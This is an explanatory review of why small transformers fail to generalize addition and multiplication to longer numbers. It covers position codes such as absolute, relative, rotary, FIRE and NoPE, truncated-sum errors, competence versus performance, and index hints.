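# Length generalization failures in addition and multiplication as evidence about how transformers do arithmetic

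## Long arithmetic in a transformer and what its errors could reveal

Length generalization is the ability of a model to answer correctly on inputs longer than any in its training data. Transformers often lack this ability in addition. A transformer that adds ten-digit numbers almost without error can fail on eleven-digit numbers, although the eleventh column follows the same rule as the other ten. In multiplication, transformers can fail even at lengths included in the training data.

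Researchers have used these failures as evidence about how models do arithmetic. A person who understands column addition can add numbers of any length, given enough time and paper, so a model that fails on numbers longer than those in its training data presumably does something else. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) draws roughly that conclusion, taking a lack of length generalization as evidence that language models "do not genuinely understand the structure of a given task". Whether the conclusion holds depends on what else could produce the same errors, which in turn depends on how a transformer computes a sum.

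### A sum as a string of tokens

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, the units that text is split into. In most experiments on arithmetic, each digit is a token, as are the plus and equals signs, so "653+49=" is a sequence of seven tokens. Large language models may split numbers differently. Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family, uses fixed three-digit chunks, according to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026). One token per digit is a convenient choice in the small-model studies because a column of the sum is then a pair of tokens.

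The network turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens. It computes a "query" vector and a "key" vector for each token, then compares each token's query with its own key and those of all earlier tokens. The larger the dot product of a query and a key, the more information moves from the key's token to the query's. The feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. In the sum above, attention would have to bring together information about the 5 and the 4 at the position where the network predicts the tens digit, and the feed-forward part could then add them. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, appends the most likely one to the sequence, and runs again to predict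 the token after that.

The transformer learns addition from examples, without a programmed rule. It is trained on many finished sums, and its parameters are adjusted to make each correct next token more probable. The networks are often small by current standards. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) mostly uses a six-layer model with 10.6 million parameters, trained from random initial values, and some of Cho and colleagues' models have a single layer.

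The number of layers is fixed, so the network does the same amount of computation for each answer digit whether the sum has three columns or thirty. It can get extra steps only by writing out extra tokens. Attention, as described so far, depends on what the tokens are but not on their order. A separate component, the position code, has to supply that order, and it matters a great deal for long sums.

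### The column rules

Number the columns of a sum from the right, with 0 for the units, 1 for the tens and so on. Write a_k and b_k for the digits of the two operands (the numbers to be added) in column k, c_k for the answer digit and r_k for the carry that leaves the column. Then

t_k = a_k + b_k + r_(k−1), c_k = t_k mod 10, r_k = ⌊t_k / 10⌋, with r_(−1) = 0.

"Mod 10" keeps the last digit, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. For 653 + 49, the units add up to 3 + 9 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The tens add up to 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds add up to 6 + 0 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 702.

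When two numbers are added, each column has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs, however long the numbers are, because the carry is always 0 or 1. A network that has learned all 200 cases has nothing more to learn about summing two digits and a carry, but it still has to find the right two digits as the string gets longer. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) splits addition into these two subtasks and identifies finding the digits as the main difficulty.

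Multiplication has no such small table. Each column collects several partial products, a partial product being one digit of the first operand times one digit of the second. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the rule as

s_k = sum of a_i·b_j over all i + j = k, c_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) mod 10, r_k = ⌊(s_k + r_(k−1)) / 10⌋.

In 12 × 34, for example, a_0 = 2, a_1 = 1, b_0 = 4 and b_1 = 3. Column 0 holds 2 × 4 = 8, which gives the digit 8 and no carry. Column 1 holds 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. Column 2 holds 1 × 3 = 3, and adding the carry gives 4, so the product is 408.

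Multiplying two-digit operands involves four partial products, and multiplying four-digit operands involves sixteen. A middle column of the four-digit product adds up four of them, which can total 324 before the incoming carry is added, so the outgoing carry can have two digits. As Bai and colleagues point out, the digit c_k depends on every partial product with i + j ≤ k, which for c_3 in a four-digit multiplication means ten of them. The total s_k + r_(k−1) combines the information needed from these products into one number, so a method that keeps track of it can go column by column, much as in addition. But unlike in addition, the arithmetic within a column gets harder as the operands grow. A transformer that fails at long multiplication may therefore be failing at this arithmetic, which is a much less plausible explanation for failures in addition.

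### Formats and scoring

Sums are normally written with the highest digit first, which is awkward for a model that generates digits in that order, because the highest digit can depend on carries from the lower ones. In 653+49=702, for example, the 7 depends on the units, since changing 49 to 46 makes the answer 699. Lee and colleagues therefore reversed the answer, so that the model writes "653+49=207" and produces the digits in the same order as the carries. Other researchers reverse the operands too.

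The model never writes the carry in this format, but it can recover it from the column just finished. If the two operand digits in that column add up to 10 or more, there was a carry; if they add up to 8 or less, there wasn't. If they add up to exactly 9, the model can tell from the digit it wrote there, since a 9 means that no carry came in and a 0 means that one came in and was passed on. In 653 + 49, for example, the tens digits 5 and 4 add up to 9 and the model has written 0, so it must add 1 to the 6 in the hundreds column. However long the sum is, each step requires only the two operand digits in the current column, the two in the previous column, and the last digit written. In the ordinary order, which starts with the leftmost digit, the first step can depend on every digit of both operands.

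Zero-padding fills the shorter operand with zeros and fixes the length of the answer, so that "653+49=702" becomes "653+049=0702". Cho and colleagues also reverse the answer, which gives "653+049=2070". With padding, the model doesn't have to line up a three-digit number with a two-digit one. This makes the task somewhat easier than ordinary addition, which matters when comparing results between papers.

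Nearly all the studies score by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right. This suits arithmetic, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, but it gives an answer with 99 correct digits out of 100 the same score as gibberish. The scores therefore don't distinguish a single error from a general failure, a difference that would help in inferring the model's method.

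### Slots, distances and place values

There are several kinds of position code. An absolute code gives each slot in the sequence a vector, which the network adds to the vector of the token in that slot. If the network learns these vectors in training, a slot that training never reached has no usable vector. For this reason, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, used an older version that computes the vectors from sines and cosines and so extends to any slot. A relative code raises or lowers the attention score between two tokens by an amount that depends only on the distance between them. In T5, a Google language model, these amounts are learned, and all distances beyond a threshold share one value. Rotary codes, now the usual choice in large language models, rotate each query and key through an angle proportional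 to its slot number, so the match between them depends on the difference between their slot numbers.

Some transformers have no positional encoding (NoPE). They still have some information about order, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so the number of tokens it can attend to depends on its position. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that the first layer of such a network can recover every token's absolute position from this alone. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it provides little evidence about whether training finds them.

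FIRE is the most elaborate of the common position codes. Li, You and colleagues (2023) designed it for long inputs in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers*. It takes the distance between a token in slot i and an earlier one in slot j, divides it by i, and feeds the fraction (i − j)/i to a small learned function that returns the adjustment to the attention score. (The full version first takes logarithms of the distance and the slot number, which spreads out the small distances, and keeps the divisor from falling below a learned threshold.) The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so long inputs never push the function outside its trained range. They do produce fractions that fall between the ones it was trained on. A distance of one slot is 1/20 at slot 20 but 1/200 at slot 200, and the network must still distinguish one slot from two.

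All of these codes describe slots or distances, but column arithmetic needs place values. Consider an n-digit sum with everything reversed and padded. The first operand fills slots 1 to n, the plus sign takes slot n + 1, and the second operand fills slots n + 2 to 2n + 1. When the model is about to write an answer digit, the two digits it needs are n and 2n + 1 slots back. The reversed format keeps these distances the same from column to column, but they change with the length of the sum. For ten digits they are 10 and 21, and for eleven they are 11 and 23. No single slot number or distance therefore means "same column" at every length. A model can learn the distances for lengths 1 to 10 as ten separate facts, and nothing in that training requires it to learn the pattern that extends to longer sums.

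Several methods directly address this mismatch. Position coupling and Abacus embeddings give digits of equal place value the same position number, and index hints put matching markers beside those digits.

### Five methods that fit the same training results

Suppose a model scores close to 100% on sums of up to ten digits, including sums absent from its training data. At least five kinds of method are worth considering as explanations, though this result soon rules one out. Their predictions for longer numbers differ, sometimes in unexpected ways.

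#### Memorized cases

A model that does well on random ten-digit sums must be computing something, not just looking up stored answers. There are about 8 × 10^19 ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, and Zhou and colleagues trained their ten-digit models on 120 million examples, so almost every random test problem is new. A model that only looked up stored answers would fail on new ten-digit problems as badly as on eleven-digit ones. The argument is weaker for one- and two-digit sums, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and a training set can hold a good share of them. The 10,000 training examples of Lee and colleagues included all hundred one-digit sums.

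#### Position-bound rules

Here the model has learned real digit arithmetic, but separately for each slot, with one rule for the digits in slots 3 and 7, another for slots 2 and 6, and so on. In an unpadded three-digit sum in ordinary order, slots 3 and 7 hold the two units digits. Add one digit to each operand, and the same slots hold the tens digit of one number and the hundreds digit of the other. Accuracy should therefore be perfect up to the trained length and collapse one digit beyond it. If the format keeps the old digits in their old slots, the model should still get the familiar columns right and make its errors in the new ones.

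Lee and colleagues favour a reading close to this. They describe what their models learn as a "mapping function constrained to trained digit lengths", which is more than memorization but less than a flexible algorithm. Their best evidence is that models trained with one length left out struggled with that length. When the missing length lies between trained ones, unfamiliar slots cannot explain the failure, because the longer sums already use all the same slots. The models seem to have learned rules tied to whole lengths.

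#### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a surface pattern that gives right answers on training-like problems without the full calculation. An obvious one in addition is to work out each carry from only the nearest columns. In principle, whether a carry enters a column depends on all the columns to its right, but the nearest one or two are usually enough to tell, because a carry passes *through* a column only when its digits add up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten. A model that looked only at the two columns to the right, and assumed that no carry arrived from further away, would get about one in 200 random three-digit sums wrong, an error rate that an ordinary test would barely detect. On random forty-digit sums, which have many more places for a long carry to occur, it would get about one in six wrong.

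If a model works out each carry from only a few nearby digits, its accuracy on random sums should decline slowly with length, and its errors should be concentrated in sums where a carry passes through many digits. Researchers can test for this shortcut with short sums such as 445 + 555. But they have to guess the shortcut first, and a model may rely on a regularity in its training data that no one has thought to test.

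#### A general procedure that cannot locate its digits

A model might learn a column rule that works at any length and still fail on longer numbers because it fetches the wrong digits. This too would make accuracy drop sharply near the longest training length, so exact match alone cannot distinguish it from rules tied to particular positions. The wrong answers sometimes can, because they should be correct sums of misplaced digits. Zhou and colleagues examined the eleven-digit errors of models trained on up to ten digits and found that the models often added digits adjacent to the right ones. This would happen if a model given eleven-digit numbers still fetched digits from ten positions back.

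The finding suggests that some of the summing machinery still works at the new length. It does not quite establish that the model has a general summing procedure, since rules tied to particular positions can also produce sums of neighbouring digits when the digits shift position, as in the three-digit example above. Knowing whether the same machinery sums every column would help distinguish the two explanations.

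#### A general procedure with occasional slips

Last, the model may have the whole procedure, including digit-finding, and simply err now and then. If it gets each answer digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets n digits right with probability p^n. At 99% per digit, that gives 0.99^20 ≈ 82% for twenty digits and 0.99^100 ≈ 37% for a hundred. Accuracy declines gradually, from 82% at twenty digits to 81% at twenty-one, and does not reach 20% until about 160. No value of p produces near-perfect scores at ten digits and near-zero scores at eleven, so a drop that sharp rules out independent slips as the explanation. A score of 37% on hundred-digit sums, however, does not show that a model doesn't know how to add, because a model that gets 99 digits in 100 right would score the same.

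Two lines of work have challenged the assumption that errors are independent, from opposite directions. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that errors in long language model outputs depend on a few decisive tokens, so accuracy falls more slowly than p^n or even levels off. That may be right for prose, but it applies poorly to a sum, where every digit must be correct.

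The more serious challenge comes from arithmetic itself, which *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested with repetitive tasks of growing length. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, had to shift letters along the alphabet, add integers, and multiply strings of quantum-mechanical operators without tools such as calculators. On all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell faster with length than it would if errors were independent. The errors therefore appear to be correlated, and a model that makes only occasional errors can still show a fairly sharp drop in accuracy as tasks get longer.

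Hou and colleagues measured the range of lengths over which accuracy drops from 80% to 20%, as a multiple of the length at which it passes 50%. Independent errors would give exactly 2, but the measured values run from 0.61 to 1.55. For a model that reaches 50% at forty digits, even the steepest of these drops would take about 24 digits. A collapse within one or two digits, exactly where the training data stop, is a different phenomenon and is still evidence against slips. A fall over twenty or thirty digits is ambiguous, and the simple p^n curve should not be used to settle its cause.

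Exact-match scoring can also make smooth changes look abrupt, because it counts each answer as entirely right or wrong. Scoring individual digits is one way to check for this. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) does so for addition models that differ only in their random training seed. Its continuous measure scores each answer by the model's worst prediction on any single token, given the correct tokens before it. On sums longer than those in training, the seeds still fall into separate clusters under this measure, so the gap between good and bad runs is not caused by exact-match scoring.

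Real models can combine these five types. A network might use a general rule for the low columns and a shortcut for the leading digit, or it might have two methods that run at once and interfere with each other.

### What an error can rule out

Examples of up to ten digits cannot by themselves determine how a model adds longer numbers. Let f be true addition, and let g agree with f on all numbers of up to ten digits and return 0 for anything longer. Both have zero error on every training example, as do infinitely many other functions. If training ends up nearer to f than to g, something other than the examples made the difference, whether the position code, the format, the way the optimizer moves through the space of weights, or luck. Luck is a plausible cause because Zhou and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random initial weights, and all of them were perfect at the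 trained lengths but varied widely in accuracy on longer numbers.

A failure on long numbers can rule out hypotheses about how a transformer does arithmetic, but it seldom identifies the right one. A sudden drop in accuracy at eleven digits rules out a general addition method that is either flawless or makes only independent errors. The drop is still consistent with rules tied to specific digit positions, or with a general method that fails to locate the digits it needs. Distinguishing between these requires knowing which digits are wrong, whether they are sums of neighbouring digits, whether they follow long carries, and whether the errors recur when the model is retrained.

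Philosophers and cognitive scientists describe this using the distinction between competence and performance, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt it to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers are quick to doubt that a language model's success shows competence but slow to doubt that its failure shows a lack of it. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), one may infer a missing capacity from a failure only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the capacity. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against inferring either competence from a single success or its absence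 from a single failure.

Millière and Rathkopf list three ways a model can fail a test despite having the capacity being tested. The test may make a demand unrelated to that capacity. For example, a model asked to say whether sentences are grammatical can do worse than the probabilities it assigns to them would suggest. The model may also have too little computation available when it answers, and succeed once it can write out intermediate steps. Or one mechanism may interfere with another. In their example, a small transformer had already formed a general circuit for modular addition, in which totals wrap around as on a clock face, but memorized answers kept lowering its test performance until further training removed them.

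Whether the inability to locate digits belongs on this list determines how much a sharp drop in accuracy at eleven digits can show about a model's grasp of addition. The case for including it is that the test could use positions the network never saw in training. With learned absolute position embeddings, the vector for such a position still has its random initial values, so the question is partly scrambled and a wrong answer shows little. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) argues that length tests in general have this problem, because a poor score doesn't separate a failure to extend the task from the effect of new positions.

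They also separate the effect of unfamiliar distances from that of unfamiliar positions. Their models had to copy ten tokens after a delay, in a window of fixed length, so no position in the test was new. Training used delays between 15 and 25 tokens. The models did well inside that range and worse outside it, and those with rotary position encodings did worst. New distances are therefore enough to cause failure without new positions. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports a similar result on tasks that track the state of simple machines. Randomly shifting the positions during training, to cover every position in the later test, improved results on longer inputs but did not make them perfect. Neither experiment involves arithmetic, but they make it unlikely that unfamiliar positions fully explain the failures there either.

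Millière and Rathkopf's own definition also supports an objection. They call a demand auxiliary when the failure comes from parts of the system that do not contribute to its successes. Finding the right digits contributes to every correct ten-digit sum. By that test, a network that has the 200 column cases but no reliable way to pair digits in longer sums lacks an important part of the competence. It seems fairest to say that such a model has learned to sum columns at any length but to *add* only at the lengths it was trained on. The charge that the test is unfair is stronger when the failure comes from an untrained slot vector.

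The same paper warns against requiring a machine to add the way people do. It counts a strange but general algorithm as competence at addition, but not a lookup table. The school method of columns and carries is therefore a convenient standard for describing errors, but departing from it is not itself an error if the model adds correctly at every length.

### What a repair can show

Researchers often try to repair the failure by changing the position code, the format or the training data. If the model then handles long sums, they conclude that what they changed had caused the failure. This assumes that the repaired model adds by the same method as the one that failed. In nearly all these experiments, however, they train the repaired model from scratch, so it ends up with different weights and may use a different method, even at lengths where both models are always right.

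If new position codes take a model from failing at eleven digits to succeeding at a hundred, then a transformer of that size can represent the procedure and training can find it, although training with the old codes and the rest of the old set-up did not. The result does not show what the old model had learned, because two explanations predict the same improvement. The old model may have had a correct rule for adding digits but failed to supply that rule with the right ones, or it may have had separate rules tied to particular positions, which training had no reason to build under the new codes.

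Researchers can learn more about a model's weights from changes that leave them fixed. If a model fails when it must answer immediately but succeeds when it can write out its steps, its success is evidence of what those weights can do. One could also freeze a trained model and change only the position numbers it receives for a longer sum. If the answers were then correct, the model must already have learned the rule for addition. Wrong answers would be harder to interpret, since the frozen network might need position information in exactly the form it was trained on. The remaining option is to trace the failed model's circuits, the groups of internal components that carry out a step.

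## Five-digit addition models tested on longer sums

Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained transformers to add numbers of up to five digits and tested them on numbers of up to twenty. Later methods handle much longer sums, but the experiment is still a useful starting point because changing only the position encoding took some models from failing almost completely at six digits to adding fifteen-digit numbers almost perfectly.

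### Set-up and scores

Unlike the transformers described so far, the models are encoders. Each token attends to every other token, including later ones, and the network predicts all the answer digits at once. Because it can't use earlier answer digits to predict later ones, it has to compute every carry within its layers.

Each number is written with its highest digit first, followed by padding tokens that fill it out to the longest test length. If there is room for three digits, 12 + 39 becomes "12_+39_", where "_" stands for padding. This format suits a relative code because, with room for twenty digits, matching digits of two equally long operands are always 21 slots apart, whether the operands have five digits or fifteen. It suits an absolute code less well, because every slot after the fifth in each operand holds only padding during training.

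Jelassi and colleagues compared ordinary transformers with universal transformers, which apply the same layer weights repeatedly. Each came in a base size (six layers, vectors of 512 numbers) and a large size (ten layers, vectors of 1,024). The researchers tested two relative position codes, both of which learn a vector for each distance. The code the paper calls "relative over keys" compares this vector only with the query, while "relative over keys and queries" also compares it with the key. All the models scored 100% on sums of up to five digits. The table gives their exact-match accuracy on longer sums, in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

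| Model | Position code | Size | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | absolute | base | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | absolute | large | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | relative, keys | base | 100 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary | relative, keys | large | 98.9 | 74.6 | 47.3 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary | relative, keys and queries | base | 96.8 | 81.1 | 25.0 | 1.1 |
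| Ordinary | relative, keys and queries | large | 100 | 99.6 | 88.2 | 19.2 |
| Universal | absolute | base | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal | absolute | large | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal | relative, keys | base | 92.1 | 70.6 | 31.2 | 0.1 |
| Universal | relative, keys | large | 100 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 18.2 |
| Universal | relative, keys and queries | base | 99.7 | 22.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal | relative, keys and queries | large | 90.8 | 58.0 | 31.1 | 1.4 |

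According to the paper's list of contributions, models trained on five-digit numbers "can generalize to 20-digit operands". In the table, the best configuration gets nearly four in five twenty-digit sums wrong. A separate model, used to study errors, gets 57% right, which is still well below what most readers would expect from that claim. The claim in the abstract is for only fifteen digits, which fits the best rows of the table.

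Relative codes made long addition possible for these networks, but the results are erratic even at fifteen digits. With the relative code over keys, increasing the model's size lowers the ordinary transformer's accuracy from 97.2% to 47.3% and raises the universal transformer's from 31.2% to 98.3%. The 47.3% is an average, and the table doesn't show whether it comes from three mediocre runs or from one good run and two bad ones.

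### A fall too steep for slips

The absolute-code models fall from 100% to about 2% with one extra digit. If they could add and only made independent errors at a constant rate per column, their scores would not drop this sharply. A score of 2% on six columns would require a per-column accuracy of 0.02^(1/6) ≈ 0.52, which would give only 0.52^5 ≈ 4% on five columns. Conversely, a score of 99.9% on five columns implies about 99.98% per column, and so about 99.9% on six columns.

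This explanation fails even if errors are correlated. The whole fall in accuracy happens between five and six digits. That one-digit span is less than 0.2 times the length at which accuracy passes 50%. For the steepest fall that Hou and colleagues measured, the same ratio was 0.61.

The true drop is probably a little steeper than the table shows. In the paper's notation, a six-digit test pair is any pair of numbers below a million. In about one pair in a hundred, both numbers have five digits or fewer, which makes the sum easy for the model. Without those pairs, the absolute-code models would score roughly 1 to 2%. A model that got five digits right and guessed the sixth at random would score 10%.

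The base standard transformer with relative position embeddings on the keys scores 97.2% at fifteen digits, or about 99.8% per column. If errors in different columns were independent, it would score about 96% at twenty digits, but it scores 21.3%. The relative embeddings therefore moved the point of failure from just beyond five digits to somewhere between fifteen and twenty, and something other than random errors causes the failure there too.

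### Errors with and without carries

Relative position codes seem to do more than help each digit find its neighbours, which a carry requires, because they also help when there are no carries. Jelassi and colleagues trained models on column-by-column addition that discards the carries, so that 99 and 35 give 24. The absolute-code model still fell from 100% accuracy at five digits to 5.3% at six and zero at ten. The relative-code model scored 97.5% at six digits, 90.5% at ten and 78.1% at twenty.

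Carries therefore don't explain why the models with absolute position embeddings fail on longer sums. Scored digit by digit, these models got the leftmost five digits of the longer answers right and failed on the rest. Those five digits are in the positions that held digits during training. This is the paper's best evidence that the models learned a rule tied to specific positions, which Jelassi and colleagues attribute to the absolute position embeddings.

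The learning curves fit this account. Absolute-code models learned the answer digits at different times, whereas relative-code models learned the first and last digits early and the middle digits together. This is weaker evidence, since some columns may be harder to learn than others.

Carries do seem to matter for the relative-code models. The base universal transformer scored 78.1% on carry-free twenty-digit sums and 0.1% on ordinary ones, although the carry-free version trained with ten times as many different first operands. In the separate model that reached 57%, nearly all the failures involved at least three carries, including two in a row, and further carries made no difference. Almost any set of failures would fit that description, because by the column rules more than 99.9% of random twenty-digit sums have at least three carries and about 98.5% have two in a row. The finding therefore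 depends on how well the model did on the few sums with fewer carries.

Wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, which exact-match scoring doesn't show. When just one digit was wrong, it was usually the first or second from the left. In this left-aligned format, those positions held digits in every training example, so unfamiliar positions are a poor explanation for the errors. However, the leading columns now have more columns to their right than they did in training. The model may have trouble passing information across that many columns, but the error counts alone don't establish this.

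### Two-digit sums left out of training

Lee and colleagues took 10,000 sums of up to three digits, removed every sum with a two-digit operand, and trained a model on the remaining 7,655. The model could not do two-digit or four-digit addition. Another model, trained on numbers of up to seven digits, failed at eight, and a third, trained on ten-digit binary numbers, failed at eleven.

An unfamiliar arrangement of symbols might explain the two-digit failure, though unfamiliar positions can't. Lee and colleagues did not pad their numbers, so the plus sign in "47+25=" comes third (not counting an opening marker), where the training sums always had a digit. A rule that depends on the plus sign's position would fail here, and so would a general rule for adding columns if it used that position to find the digits.

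Lee and colleagues tested a model that wrote out its working and had trained on sums of up to three digits. Given 8465 + 3541, it copied the operands as 846 and 351, dropping a different digit from each, and then added those two numbers correctly to get 1197. When the researchers supplied every intermediate step, correctly worked, the model still wrote 1206 as the final answer instead of 12006. The first attempt shows that a wrong sum can contain a good deal of correct addition, though models that answer without written steps may fail differently.

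### Sums of the lowest digits

The most regular errors come from models given numbers in fixed slots, right-aligned and padded with leading zeros. In *It Ain't That Bad*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained small decoders on three-digit operands and tested them on longer ones. For 1,349 + 2,705, the addition model gave 1,054, which is 349 + 705. For 3,128 × 4,256, the multiplication model gave 32,768, which is 128 × 256. Both answers leave out the thousands digits. They checked the outputs against this pattern for every pair of numbers below 10,000 and found no exceptions.

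A follow-up states the pattern as a general rule. According to Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning*, an absolute-code model trained on n-digit addition computes

f(a, b) = (a mod 10^n) + (b mod 10^n).

A model trained on n-digit sums keeps only the lowest n digits of each operand and adds them. With n = 4, it would answer 12345 + 67891 with 10236, the sum of 2345 and 7891, instead of 80236. The paper checked this rule on random sums of five to nine digits, with 10,000 tests at each length. At every length, the answers from the model trained on four-digit sums matched the truncated sum 100% of the time and the true sum 0% of the time.

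This behaviour is unsurprising given the training data. The slots for the fifth digits always held zeros in training, so they didn't help predict the answer. The fifth digit of the answer was always the carry out of the fourth column, either 0 or 1, and the leading 1 in 10236 is that carry.

Xu and colleagues also present the rule as a theorem for a model with unlimited training. The theorem is less convincing than the outputs, because a function that added the fifth digits correctly would also fit the training data perfectly. The conclusion therefore needs a further assumption about how training treats digits that never vary. In the experiments, those digits had no effect on the trained models' answers.

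Modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by some number p, provides a stricter check. If A and B are the numbers formed by the dropped digits, truncation removes (A + B) × 10,000 from the sum. For p = 150, this leaves the remainder unchanged exactly when A + B is divisible by 3, so a truncating model should be right about a third of the time. The measured accuracy on five to nine digits was between 32.3% and 33.7%. For p = 151, a truncating model should score zero at five digits, where A + B is too small to be a multiple of 151, and about 0.66% from six digits on. The model scored 0.0% at five digits and 0.6% to 0.7% on longer inputs. The 33% score for p = 150 comes entirely from sums where the dropped digits don't affect the remainder, though it could easily be mistaken for partial success at addition.

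### What a position-bound rule explains

In the left-aligned format of Jelassi and colleagues, the carry-free model got the five highest digits correct, while in the right-aligned format of Xu and colleagues, the models got the lowest digits correct. In both cases, the correct digits were in slots that had held varying digits in training. This pattern is what a rule tied to position predicts, and it is hard to explain by place value.

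Alignment also explains why models had trouble with shorter sums in Lee and colleagues' work but mostly not in Xu and colleagues'. Leading zeros keep a two-digit number's units and tens in their usual slots, and Xu and colleagues' models trained only on sums with at least one four-digit operand scored 100% on one-, two- and three-digit sums. The exception was when *both* operands always had four digits in training. Accuracy on three-digit sums was then 72.6%, presumably because the training data never had a zero in the thousands slot.

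But truncated sums don't show that the model has a separate rule for each column, because a single procedure applied to only the four lowest columns would give the same answers. Distinguishing the two would require looking inside the network or finding a way to give the trained model familiar columns in new positions.

One result from Jelassi and colleagues comes close to such a test, and it counts against the strict version of the position-bound rule. They trained absolute-code models to give sums modulo 100, which depend only on the last two digits of each operand. If the padding follows the numbers in this task too, as their description of the format implies, the last two digits of a ten-digit operand are in slots nine and ten, which held only padding during training. A model with rules only for the first five slots should then be right about 1% of the time. The models scored 99.5% at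 six digits, 73.3% at ten and 21.3% at twenty.

So an absolute-code network can sometimes make use of digits in new slots, at least when the answer always has the same length. Jelassi and colleagues conclude that changes in the length of the answer are an important part of the failure in ordinary addition. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but accuracy still declines steadily with length on the modular task, while the right-aligned models of Xu and colleagues stay at 100% on the same task up to nine digits. New slots evidently do harm even when they don't cause a collapse. (Later studies gave absolute codes random starting positions in training, which removes the untrained slots.)

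The theory explains the results for relative codes less well. Xu and colleagues argue that a relative-code model trained on n digits should add longer numbers correctly except when a carry travels further than any in training, and that the probability of failure is below 1/10^(n−1), or one in 10,000 for n = 5. They ran no relative-code addition experiments and cite Jelassi and colleagues as confirmation, although the best configuration in that table fails on 79% of twenty-digit sums. Even if the bound applied to each column separately, the failure rate over twenty columns would be at most 0.2%. Relative codes make the procedure in the argument possible, but the trained models evidently did not learn quite that procedure.

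### Doing without position codes

If slot numbers tie a model to its training lengths, one option is to leave them out. In September 2026, Nevermann and Gros reported testing this on delayed-copying tasks. At delays outside the training range, decoders without a position code were more accurate than those with rotary codes or with ALiBi, a relative code that lowers attention in proportion to distance. This held whether the model had to copy all ten tokens or only the even numbers among them. Training on a wider range of delays helped the models copy over longer delays, but the gain was less than proportional.

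The advantage of models without a position code depended on vector size. The main models had eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers. When Nevermann and Gros shrank the vectors, models without a code performed poorly even at delays they had trained on, while models with rotary codes or ALiBi did much better. The plotted results are from the best of five runs, chosen by a total score that includes accuracy at untrained delays, although the differences between runs were minor. The study did not test absolute codes.

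Removing the position code would not work for the encoders used by Jelassi and colleagues. A decoder can do without one only because its tokens never attend to later tokens. In an encoder, every token can attend to every other, so without a position code the model would receive 12 + 39 and 21 + 39 as the same collection of tokens and could not give them different answers.

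## Index hints, and training runs that agree on short sums but differ on long ones

An index hint is a marker, usually a letter, placed before a digit in the text of a sum. Digits of equal place value get the same marker, so the network does not have to work out which digits share a column, as it does with position codes alone. With padding to four columns, 653 + 49 becomes "a0b6c5d3+a0b0c4d9=", where d marks the units, c the tens, b the hundreds and a the thousands. The model has to write the markers in its answer too. Hattie Zhou, Bradley and colleagues introduced this format for addition in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023).

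In reversed order, the answer to this sum is "d2c0b7a0". A model could produce it as follows.

1. It writes d, the last marker in the question. It finds the two earlier d's and reads the digits after them, 3 and 9. They add up to 12, so it writes 2.
2. It writes c, the marker before d. The digits after the earlier c's are 5 and 4, and the units column produced a carry, so the total is 10 and it writes 0.
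3. It writes b and finds 6 and 0. The tens digits add up to 9, but the model wrote 0 there, so a carry came through and it writes 7.
4. It writes a, finds 0 and 0 with no carry, and writes 0. No marker comes before a, so it stops.

Transformers readily learn to find an earlier copy of the current token and read what came after it, using attention heads called induction heads. With index hints, one layer copies each marker's identity into the digit after it, and in a later layer the current marker, say d, attends to the digits that carry a d. A sum has two such digits, one in each addend, so attention can split between them and output an average of their vectors, from which the feed-forward layer can compute the column total.

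None of this depends on how far back the digits are. In the plain format, one extra digit increased the distances from 10 and 21 slots to 11 and 23. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, analysed how such growth affects a single attention head that uses only positions. They fitted the head at one length, then counted how often it still attended to the right token at new positions in longer inputs. With rotary codes, a head that attends to the previous token was always right. For copying, where the distance grows with the input, the score was zero. Performance on an induction task still generalized to longer inputs despite a positional score of zero, because the tokens themselves identified the target. Their main theorem doesn't cover addition, because the answers depend on the digits, but finding those digits involves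 the same kind of growing distance as copying.

Index hints need more markers than the longest training sum uses. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues used an ordered list of 102 markers and labelled each sum with a random consecutive stretch of it, so a model trained on forty-digit sums sees the whole list over the course of training. A hundred-digit sum has 101 columns after padding, so the list is just long enough to label it.

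The hints also make the task easier, because whoever writes the question has already aligned the columns. A model that succeeds with them has learned to add labelled columns, but not necessarily to align the digits of ordinary numbers itself.

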